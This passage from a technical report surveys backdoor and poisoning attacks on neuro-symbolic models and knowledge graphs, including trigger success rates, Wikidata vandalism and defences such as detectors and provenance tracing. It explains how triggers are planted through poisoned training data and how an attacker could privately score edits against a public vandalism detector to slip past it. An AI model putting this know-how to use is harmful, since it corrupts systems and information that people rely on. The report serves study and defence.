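Corallo and colleagues used DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. In one of the test tasks, the network sees an image of a handwritten digit, and the program multiplies that digit by a second one, the context, which it receives as an ordinary number. The network gives each of the ten possible digits a probability. DeepProbLog then computes the probability of an answer y by adding up the probabilities of all the symbols that lead to it:

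P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · [z and c entail y]

Here x is the image, c the context and z a possible symbol. The bracket is 1 if the program derives y from z and c, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 to the digit 3, 0.2 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, and the context is 4. Then the answer 12 gets 0.7, 32 gets 0.2, 20 gets 0.1 and every other answer gets exactly 0.

Training requires only images and final answers, not labels for the digits. If the right answer is 12 and the context is 4, training raises the probability of 12, which it can do only by raising the probability of the digit 3.

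Other neuro-symbolic models give weaker guarantees. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, contrast DeepProbLog with the semantic loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules during training. The network does not use the rules when it makes predictions, so it can still give a forbidden answer.

### Planting a backdoor

As with the backdoors in graph neural networks described earlier, the poisoned model answers normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. If τ(x) is the image x with the trigger added, y the right answer and t the attacker's target, the attacker wants

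f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = t

The attacker in these experiments supplies part of the training data. They add the trigger to 10% of the images and change those images' answers to the target. They cannot alter the program or the context, and they don't know the network's architecture.

Corallo and colleagues tried four triggers. BadNet adds a small patch to the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, FTrojan changes some of its frequency components, and ReFool blends in a reflection. There were also four tasks:

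- **Addition** and **multiplication** of a handwritten digit and a context digit.
- **Clothing**, where the model identifies an item in an image. The program allows only items that suit the same season as a given second item and belong on a different part of the body.
- **Driving**, where the network recognises 21 yes-or-no facts about a street scene, and the program derives whether to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

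For each task, they also trained a plain network with the same image encoder and data, but with a learned final layer instead of the program. The success rate counts only images that the model gets right without the trigger and whose right answer is not already the target. The table shows this rate for BadNet as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

| Task and target | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
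|---|---|---|
| Addition, 9 | 99.8 | 9.8 |
| Multiplication, 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Clothing, bag | 99.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 99.4 | 58.8 |
| Driving, stop | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Driving, no action | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Driving, forward and stop | 99.7 | 0.0 |

No two digits multiply to 13, so DeepProbLog gives that answer a probability of zero whatever the network learns. The plain network has no such limit, but its average of 59.9% combines very different results. The standard deviation of 0.489 is what three complete successes and two complete failures would produce. According to the paper's text, every attack on the plain network reached 13 at least 84% of the time, which does not match the paper's table.

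The driving results show that the program blocks only the outputs its rules forbid. Neither "no action" nor "forward and stop" occurs in the original data, but the rules forbid only "forward and stop". The attack therefore never produced that pair, but it produced "no action" almost every time.

WaNet and ReFool gave similar results in multiplication, reaching 0 in 96.3% and 91.3% of cases and never reaching 13. In driving, WaNet was weaker, with success rates of 47% to 59% for the actions the rules allow. FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks even against the plain network, so those results don't show the program's effect.

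The program did not stop the network from learning the trigger. Corallo and colleagues found that triggered images formed a separate cluster in DeepProbLog's internal representations, even when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data. With 10% poisoned, the arithmetic models still answered 98% to 99% of clean questions correctly.

### Predicting which targets work

Corallo and colleagues explain the differences between targets with a quantity they call reachability. It is the largest share of contexts in which one forced symbol makes the program produce the target:

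R(t) = max over z of the share of contexts c for which z and c entail t

For multiplication with ten equally common contexts, it works out as follows:

- **Target 0:** If the network reads every triggered image as 0, the product is 0 in all ten contexts, so R = 1.
- **Target 13:** No digit gives 13 in any context, so R = 0.
- **Target 24:** Reading the image as 3 works only when the context is 8, and reading it as 4 works only when the context is 6. The digits 6 and 8 also work in one context each, so R = 0.1.

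These values are close to the measured success rates of 99.9%, 0% and 10.0%. The same effect appears in the clothing task, where a T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten context items (trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags). The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time in those four contexts and never in the other six. The overall success rate exceeds 40% because the four compatible items are more common in the test data.

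Corallo and colleagues describe reachability as an upper bound on any attack's success. Their definition establishes this only for triggers that make the network assign the same symbol to every image. The bound also holds for a mixture of symbols that does not depend on the context, because the average success rate over digits cannot exceed the rate for the best digit.

An attacker who can see the context could get around this limit by planting one trigger for each digit and choosing the right one each time. For multiplication, the target 24 is possible in four of the ten contexts, so the best success rate would rise from 10% to 40%. For addition, every context has a digit that gives the target 9, so the best rate would rise from 10% to 100%. Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attack. For driving, where all the symbols come from the image, reachability is 1 for a possible answer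 and 0 for an impossible one.

### Attackers who accept any wrong answer

In the untargeted version, the attacker adds one to the answer of each poisoned example and counts any wrong answer as a success. The table leaves out FTrojan, which failed on arithmetic, and shows the range, in percent, across the other three triggers.

| Task | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56–98 | 83–93 |
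| Multiplication | 80–91 | 1–52 |
| Clothing | 98–100 | 74–78 |
| Driving | 44–95 | 43–96 |

The logic program made little difference on the driving task, and on the addition task two of the three triggers worked better against DeepProbLog than against the plain network. The network can match the false answers in the addition task by reading each triggered digit as one higher, since raising one digit by one raises the sum by one.

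Multiplication looks much safer, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to its large number of possible answers. A more specific reason may be that most of the altered answers are impossible. If the attacker changes 3 × 4 = 12 to 13, no reading of the image can produce the new answer. Adding one to a product gives another multiple of the context only when the context is 1, so the network can learn nothing consistent from most of the poisoned examples.

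The low figures for multiplication reflect a poor choice of attack more than a robust model. The attack that targeted 0 as the answer succeeded in 91% to 99.9% of the cases it was scored on. Only 19 of the 100 digit pairs have a true product of 0, so this attack would make roughly 74% to 81% of all answers wrong.

### How a rule can spread an error

A rule can also turn one mistake into two. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, gives an example with two images of digits from 1 to 4 that must add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. The network gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.9, but the second image is so unclear that the network rates all four digits almost equally likely, with 4 slightly ahead. Here the rule helps by raising the probability of the correct pair from about 0.23 to about 0.9.

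An attacker then alters the first image so that the network is 90% sure it shows a 2. Without the rule, the model answers (2, 4), and one digit is wrong. With the rule, it has to choose a pair that adds up to 5, so it answers (2, 3), still with about 90% confidence, and both digits are wrong.

The outcome depends on how clear the second image is. If the network gave 0.97 to the digit 4 and 0.01 to each of the others, the pair (1, 4) would have a weight of 0.1 · 0.97 = 0.097, compared with 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 for (2, 3), so the rule would correct the attacker's change.

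### Right answers from wrong symbols

Even without an attacker, a model can give the right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. This is called a reasoning shortcut. For example, if the training set contains only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different readings of the four digits fit the data, and only one is correct.

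The same thing can happen with a rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A car whose network labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time. If an engineer reuses that network in an ambulance that may pass red lights when no pedestrian is present, the ambulance could drive into people. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The stopping rule has one, because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

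Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, measured how much better a model can be at predicting answers than at predicting the symbols behind them. On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 for the actions but only 39.4 for the 21 facts behind them. Training it on labels for those facts raised the fact score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. In an addition task whose training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, the scores were 85.1 for the sums and 0.1 for the digits.

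More data alone does not eliminate shortcuts. When the training data covered every pair, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models that fitted it well still contained a shortcut. None did when the network had to process each digit separately. In another experiment, training on sums and products together raised the score for digits from 0 to 99.8.

Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit shortcuts, but their arithmetic tasks could hardly show this because they leave little room for shortcuts. Once the context is known, a sum determines the digit in the image, and so does a product unless the context is 0. Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs about a model. Someone could prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the proof is of little use if the symbol means something else.

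### Where logic makes a model harder to fool

The best evidence for protection comes from tests on unpoisoned models. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares plain neural networks with models built in Scallop, a language that extends Datalog with probabilities. Scallop uses only the most likely proofs of each answer, which takes less computation than summing over all proofs, as DeepProbLog does. The attacker knows the whole model, including the program, and makes small changes to each input after training.

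In the table, attack success is the percentage of the original accuracy that the attack removes. Ranges cover results from versions of Scallop that consider different numbers of proofs.

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Scallop | Attack success, plain | Attack success, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6–6.7 |
| Count the 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 |
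| Classify everyday images | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 |
| Identify leaves | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 |

Logic clearly helped in both digit tasks, where models with and without it were almost equally accurate when not under attack. There, the program replaces layers that would otherwise have to learn arithmetic from examples, so an attacker cannot exploit errors in those layers. In three of the other four tasks, the models with logic were easier to fool.

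The path task also contained a shortcut. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between them, but it switched a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. Richards and colleagues link this shortcut to the model's vulnerability, but it cannot fully explain the pattern, because Scallop also did worse on leaves and speech, where they report no shortcut.

There is also a theoretical case for robustness. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study models in which a network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a separate probabilistic model infers the class from them. They prove that, if the attributes are independent given the image,

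change in class probabilities ≤ change in attribute probabilities

If an attack moves 10 percentage points of probability between combinations of attributes, the class probabilities move by at most 10 points. The reasoning step therefore adds no weakness of its own, but it doesn't make a weak recogniser more robust either. The proof does not cover programs that discard forbidden combinations and rescale the rest, as in Teso's example. If the allowed combinations hold only 2% of the probability, split into 1.5% and 0.5%, moving one percentage point from the first to the second lowers the first answer's rescaled probability from 75% to 25%.

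Chen and Zhao also propose a more robust version, RNPC, which tolerates some wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red, round and has a slash, and an attacker makes the network see blue. If no known sign is blue, round and slashed, RNPC counts that combination towards the nearest known sign. The number of wrong attributes it can tolerate is

r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

where d is the smallest number of attributes in which two classes differ, and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 3, it tolerates one wrong attribute, and with d = 1 or 2, none. Chen and Zhao report that RNPC resisted three types of attack better than existing models of this kind while staying accurate on clean images.

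The formula may help explain why logic gave so little protection for everyday images in the tests by Richards and colleagues. Their program distinguishes a cat from a dog only by its retractable claws, and a deer from a horse only by its antlers, so d = 1 and an attacker can change the answer by changing one symbol. In Teso's example, any two valid pairs of digits differ in both positions, so d = 2, which is enough to detect a single error but not to correct it.

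### From images to triples

All of these attack experiments use images, except one that uses speech, and none involves a knowledge graph. The closest evidence from graphs concerns a shortcut that a model learned without an attacker. In *MARS*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) trained a neural agent to find paths from drugs to the biological processes they cause, in a graph of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes. Rules written from domain knowledge were meant to guide the agent towards plausible chains of molecular interactions. The agent often reached the right process by favouring proteins with many triples, regardless of the rules. DeLong and colleagues could reduce this bias once they had found it. An attacker might be able to exploit the bias by adding triples to a chosen protein, but the paper did not test this.

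The logical part of the argument applies to graphs, because a fixed program cannot derive an answer that the available facts do not entail, whether those facts come from an image or a text. The success rates do not transfer, because arithmetic leaves very few ways to reach most answers, while many rules in knowledge graphs are as permissive as those for driving.

Suppose a network reads documents to find people's birthplaces, and a trusted graph stores which country each city is in. An attacker who wants Ana to count as born in Japan needs the network to read "Osaka" as her birthplace. The same misreading would work for any other person, so reachability is 1, as it is in multiplication when the target product is 0.

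A stricter rule could lower reachability. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if the supplier the network reads on it matches the supplier in a stored contract. A trigger that makes the network read "Acme" then works only for contracts with Acme. If those are 2% of contracts, reachability is 0.02. If the rule only required the supplier to be on an approved list, a trigger for any approved name would work on every invoice. The stricter rule protects the company because the contracts differ from case to case and the attacker cannot change them. An attacker who could edit the contract triples could make any invoice match.

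## Which defences work, and do the two kinds of system need different ones?

Embeddings and exact reasoners can share any defence that acts on the graph, such as reviewing edits or rejecting malformed triples. They need different defences against the bad changes that get through. Training can limit how far a false triple moves an embedding. An exact reasoner has no equivalent, but it can show which triples produced a wrong answer. How much protection a system needs depends first on how easily an attacker can change its graph.

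### Who can edit Wikidata?

Anyone can edit most of Wikidata, even without an account. Changes appear immediately, and volunteers check them afterwards. Wikidata had 118,982,713 items (its term for entities) in September 2025, according to HPI's *WikiWatch* (2025).

Volunteers look at only a small share of Wikidata edits. According to *Consider injecting only non-autopatrolled edits of Wikidata to recent changes*, a discussion among the site's engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator, 97.3% of edits come from bots, administrators or trusted users, and the software marks these as reviewed. At about five page changes a second, the rate in a short sample from 2026, the other 2.7% would amount to roughly 11,700 edits a day. If an attacker gained a trusted account, the software would mark their edits as reviewed too.

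Editors agreed to bar new and unregistered users from changing any item that 500 or more Wikimedia pages use, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Obscure items remain open, and they are likely to have few triples, which makes their vectors the easiest to move. Protection can also preserve a bad edit. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, describes how administrators locked the Wikipedia article on the politician Kaja Kallas while it contained a slanted account, which blocked corrections.

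*Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) gives the most detailed count of vandalism, though it is old. It covers 24 million manual edits made up to November 2014. Administrators and other privileged users had rolled back 103,205 of them, and a check of 1,000 of these found that 86% were vandalism. Anonymous users had made 86% of the rolled-back edits, but blocking all anonymous editing would be a crude defence, because only 12% of anonymous edits were rolled back.

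Undetected vandalism was probably more common. Heindorf and colleagues also checked 1,000 edits that had attracted no suspicion and found 11 cases of vandalism. Scaled up, that is about 260,000 missed edits, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly lie between 130,000 and 470,000. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) applied a similar rate to a longer edit history and estimated 800,000.

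There is less evidence of coordinated campaigns. Pokharel and colleagues state that such campaigns have targeted Wikidata, but they cite a list of incidents on Wikipedia. Even on Wikipedia, investigators could clearly attribute few cases to a state, according to Gizmodo's account of ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022). One persistent user can still achieve a lot. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025) traced how David Woodard, an obscure artist, came to have articles in 335 Wikipedia projects. A single account had created many of them, and hardly anyone had noticed.

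### How long do bad edits last?

Most figures on this come from Wikipedia, where volunteers remove crude vandalism quickly. The Signpost, the site's community newspaper, estimated in 2009 that half of it disappeared within four minutes but about 10% lasted for months or years. More recently, tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reported the Wikimedia Foundation as saying that volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes.

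Plausible errors last much longer. When a journal retracts a paper that Wikipedia already cites, editors take a median of 3.68 years to correct the citation, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. In the study, *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), 32.9% of the problematic citations remained uncorrected. Nobody planted these errors, but a well-formatted false triple might survive for similar reasons.

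Whether a short-lived edit does harm depends on how the system reads the graph. Suppose a false triple stays up for 43 minutes. A reasoner that queries the live graph can give wrong answers for those 43 minutes and recovers when someone reverts the edit. An embedding trained on a weekly copy has only a 0.4% chance of including the triple, if the edit comes at a random time:

43 minutes / 10,080 minutes ≈ 0.004

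But if the copy includes the false triple, that triple affects the model until the next training run, long after the graph is correct again. An attacker who knows when the operator makes the copy can post the edit just before then.

### Closed graphs with open sources

Even if a company bars outsiders from its graph and checks new triples before using them, an attacker can still tamper with the sources those triples come from. On 12 August 2026, Google's information panel listed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as having died that day, although he was alive. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, traced the error to vandalism on Wikipedia. Users made 22 changes to Altman's article that day, compared with five in the previous month, according to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026). Volunteers took between 1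 and 43 minutes to revert the false edits.

OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident, but according to tbreak, the false death date came from Google's Knowledge Graph, which fills its information panels automatically from public sources.

Faster reverts would not have prevented every such case. In 2018, someone added "Nazism" to the ideology of the California Republican Party on Wikipedia. Another editor removed it within a minute, but Google had apparently copied the page by then, as Poynter (2018) reported. Google said it has systems to catch vandalism before it reaches search results, but that some errors get through. According to Gizmodo, Apple's Siri announced the death of the comics writer Stan Lee the same year, while he was still alive, after a user added a false date of death to Wikidata.

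A bank's graph has a similar weakness. Bhardwaj points out that money launderers can manipulate their own personal details and transactions, which the bank then records as facts.

### Are budgets of 2% to 10% realistic?

The untargeted attacks described earlier changed between 2% and 10% of a graph. Wikidata had 1,149,471,184 statements in December 2020, according to *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), so 2% would be about 23 million. At five edits a second, all of Wikidata's users and bots together would take 53 days to make that many edits. The volunteers' queue would take more than five years to process them at its normal volume. One edit can change several statements, which would shorten these times, but the attack would still be hard to miss.

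Actual vandalism has been far smaller. About 40% of the vandalism edits that Heindorf and colleagues counted over two years affected structured content. That is roughly 41,000 edits, equal to less than 0.1% of the more than 50 million triples Wikidata had at the time.

Budgets of several percent make more sense for small graphs. They are also close to or below the natural error rate of automatically extracted graphs. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the triples in NELL, some 600,000, are wrong. The untargeted experiments are therefore better evidence about the effects of poor data than about a likely attack on Wikidata.

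The targeted attacks are more realistic. A single account could delete one triple per target, as in the attacks on embeddings, or up to 11, as in LoSA. Even ROAR's 50 to 100 false triples would be less than 1% of the daily review queue.

### What each defence does for each system

The table shows how the main defences apply to an embedding and to an exact reasoner.

| Defence | Embedding | Exact reasoner |
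|---|---|---|
| Review of edits | Has to reverse a change before the next training copy | Restores the answer once someone reverses the change |
| Error detection | Can remove a doubtful triple or reduce its weight | Can remove it or keep it |
| Check against other sources | Same check | Same check |
| Noise-resistant training | Limits the effect of isolated false triples | Does not apply |
| Certified bounds | Require many separately trained models | Follow from the derivations, for deletions only |
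| Type constraints | Same check | Same check |
| Provenance records | Identify suspects, whose influence is an estimate | Combine with derivations to identify the exact source |

### Detecting vandalism

Automatic detectors rank edits so that volunteers can check the most suspicious ones first. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a detector that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing the volunteers' workload by 98%. It relied much more on who made an edit than on what the edit changed.

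*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes Graph2Text, a program that makes more use of an edit's content. It replaces the identifiers in a changed triple with English labels and marks the change as an insertion, a removal or an alteration. A multilingual language model scores the resulting text, and a second classifier combines this score with details such as the age of the editor's account. The program scores a randomly chosen bad edit higher than a randomly chosen good one 92.4% of the time. To find 99% of the bad edits, volunteers would have to check 29% of all edits, compared with 55% using the older system, ORES. To find 90% with Graph2Text, they would have to check 9%.

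In these figures, an edit counts as bad if somebody reverted it, so a falsehood that nobody noticed counts as good. To reduce this problem, Trokhymovych and colleagues had an experienced editor judge a separate sample. Of the 755 edits with a clear verdict, volunteers would have to check about 30% to find 99% of the bad ones.

The detector may be better at catching deletions than subtle additions, but the published evidence is weak. In the study's data, editors had reverted 35% of removals and 11% of insertions. The sample deliberately over-represents reverted edits, so only the difference between the two rates is meaningful. If attackers' deletions are also more likely to be caught, both kinds of system would benefit, since deletions did more damage than additions in most of the experiments on embeddings.

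Trokhymovych and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works, although they warn that open code could help one. Wikimedia has also published the trained model, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* shows. Scores for new edits have been public since July 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. An attacker can therefore score different versions of an edit privately and submit the one that looks least suspicious to the detector. Waiting for an account to age would probably lower the score further.

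### Detecting false triples

Error detectors examine the graph regardless of who edited it. Rule-based detectors flag triples that break common patterns. HEAR, one of the programs in the 2025 survey, checks a triple against the other paths between its two entities. For example, if Ana was born in Lyon and Lyon is in France, that path supports a triple giving France as her country of birth. *Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) compresses the graph to a small set of fundamental triples and reconstructs the rest from them. It treats any triple missing from the reconstruction as an error.

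Such tools suit extracted graphs, where errors are common and mostly unrelated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false triples and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. In 1,000 triples from a graph like NELL, about 260 of them false, it would flag 234 false triples and about 7 true ones. If only one triple in 1,000 were false, it would flag 90 false triples and 999 true ones in every 100,000, and deleting everything flagged would damage the graph more than the attack had.

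Attackers can also supply the evidence that these detectors look for. The composition attack and MaSS add whole paths that support a false conclusion, so a detector that relies on paths may rate that conclusion as more credible. Xi and colleagues' filter against ROAR had a related problem because it scored triples with the attacker's formula.

### Checking other sources

A system can require at least q of its n sources to agree before it accepts a triple. An attacker who controls q − 1 sources then cannot insert a false triple. If all n sources had a true triple, an attacker who deletes it from n − q of them cannot remove it from the system. With three out of five, the system tolerates two compromised sources in either case. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the rule, and it protects embeddings and reasoners equally.

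Checking a claim against several sources requires the sources to be independent. Wikidata and Siri would look like two sources for Stan Lee's death, but Siri had copied Wikidata. An attacker can also write a second source, and the professional threat hunters in the earlier experiment accepted machine-written reports as readily as genuine ones.

The rule would also exclude the many true facts that appear in only one source. It would have kept the false date of death out of Altman's panel, since no major news outlet had reported it, but it would also delay news of real deaths. An operator could apply it only to the relations where an error does the most harm.

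### Training that resists noise

An embedding model can train on a doubtful triple but give it less weight. CAGED, described in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), does this by learning to detect errors while it learns the vectors.

The TransE calculation from earlier shows what this achieves. Give each triple a weight cᵢ between 0 and 1. The entity's position is then a weighted average:

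h = Σ cᵢ(tᵢ − rᵢ) / Σ cᵢ

If a true triple and a false triple put an entity at positions 2 units apart and have equal weights, the false triple moves the entity by 1 unit. If training reduces the false triple's weight from 1 to 0.1, the entity moves only 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18 units.

It is hard to decide which triple to distrust. If the attacker adds two false triples that agree with each other, the true one looks like the error. Reducing its weight to 0.1 moves the entity by 4/2.1, or about 1.9, compared with 1.33 under equal weights, so the defence strengthens the attack. Weighting should therefore work best against scattered errors about well-documented entities. As with defences for graph neural networks, a test with random errors would not show how well it works against an attacker who has planned for it.

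### Bounds that hold for any attacker

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every possible attack within a given budget. Gosch, Chen and colleagues' voting method for graph neural networks could in principle protect an embedding too, by splitting the triples into parts and training a separate model on each. With 50 parts, adding or deleting any 24 triples would not change a unanimous answer.

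Each part would contain very few triples per entity, however. An entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37.5 training triples on average, which is less than one per part. In WN18RR, the average is about 4.3, so a typical entity would be missing from more than 90% of the parts, and most of the models would vote on it without having been trained on it.

For an exact reasoner with plain Horn rules, a conclusion's derivations determine how many deletions it can survive. If breaking every derivation takes at least k deletions, the conclusion survives any k − 1. No similar guarantee exists against false conclusions, because a single added triple may be enough to prove one.

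Redundant facts help protect both kinds of system. In an embedding, they dilute the effect of false triples and make up for deleted ones. In an exact reasoner, they help only against deletion, and only if they provide an independent derivation of the same conclusion.

### Constraints on what a triple may look like

SHACL, a W3C standard published in 2017, lets the owner of a graph write conditions that its data must meet. For example, a condition might require every bornIn triple to join a person to a place. A program then reports violations, and the owner can reject an edit that causes one before it reaches an embedding or a reasoner.

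If an OWL ontology states that all values of bornIn are places, a reasoner given (Ana, bornIn, Ben) concludes that Ben is a place rather than rejecting the triple. A SHACL constraint with similar wording checks whether the graph already classifies Ben as a place. An attacker who can also add (Ben, type, Place) could pass this check, so the owner has to protect the type triples as well.

Type constraints would stop some of the attacks described earlier. They would reject (Japan, citizenOf, Ana), the kind of reversed triple that the symmetry attack needs, and many of the random replacements in the untargeted tests. They would accept (Lyon, locatedIn, Japan), because both cities and countries are places. ROAR only adds a relation between two categories if that relation already connects them, so a check based on those categories would accept all its triples. Heindorf and colleagues note that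 the 40% of real vandalism that occurred in structured content satisfied all the formatting constraints.

Constraints are even weaker against deletions. A rule that every person must have a birthplace would flag the deletion of Ana's, but in an incomplete graph it would also flag everyone whose birthplace was never recorded. Wikidata's constraints produce warnings but do not block edits.

### Tracing an error to its source

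If the graph's owner records who added each triple and from which document, an exact reasoner can trace a wrong answer to its origin. Suppose a conclusion has two derivations, one from triples a and b, and the other from c and d. Database researchers write this as

a · b + c · d

where the product means that both triples are necessary and the sum means that either derivation is enough. If an auditor finds that a malicious account added a, setting a to 0 leaves c · d, so the conclusion still stands. If the same account also added c, nothing remains and the conclusion disappears. The auditor can repeat this for every conclusion without retraining anything.

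Finding one bad triple can also lead to others by the same person. Heindorf and colleagues found that registered vandals made an average of 6.4 bad edits per account, compared with 1.7 per IP address for anonymous vandals.

The same records are less useful for an embedding. They show which triples the account added, but not which of them caused a particular wrong answer, since every triple in the training set may have affected the vectors. The auditor can estimate each triple's influence with the methods attackers use to choose deletions, but those estimates can be unreliable, as the conflicting results for ConvE showed. The dependable remedy is to delete everything the account added and retrain the model.

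Derivations don't help when the attacker has deleted something, because a missing conclusion has no derivation to inspect. The auditor then needs the graph's edit history to see what was deleted and who deleted it. An embedding's owner needs that history too, along with a copy of the exact graph it was trained on.
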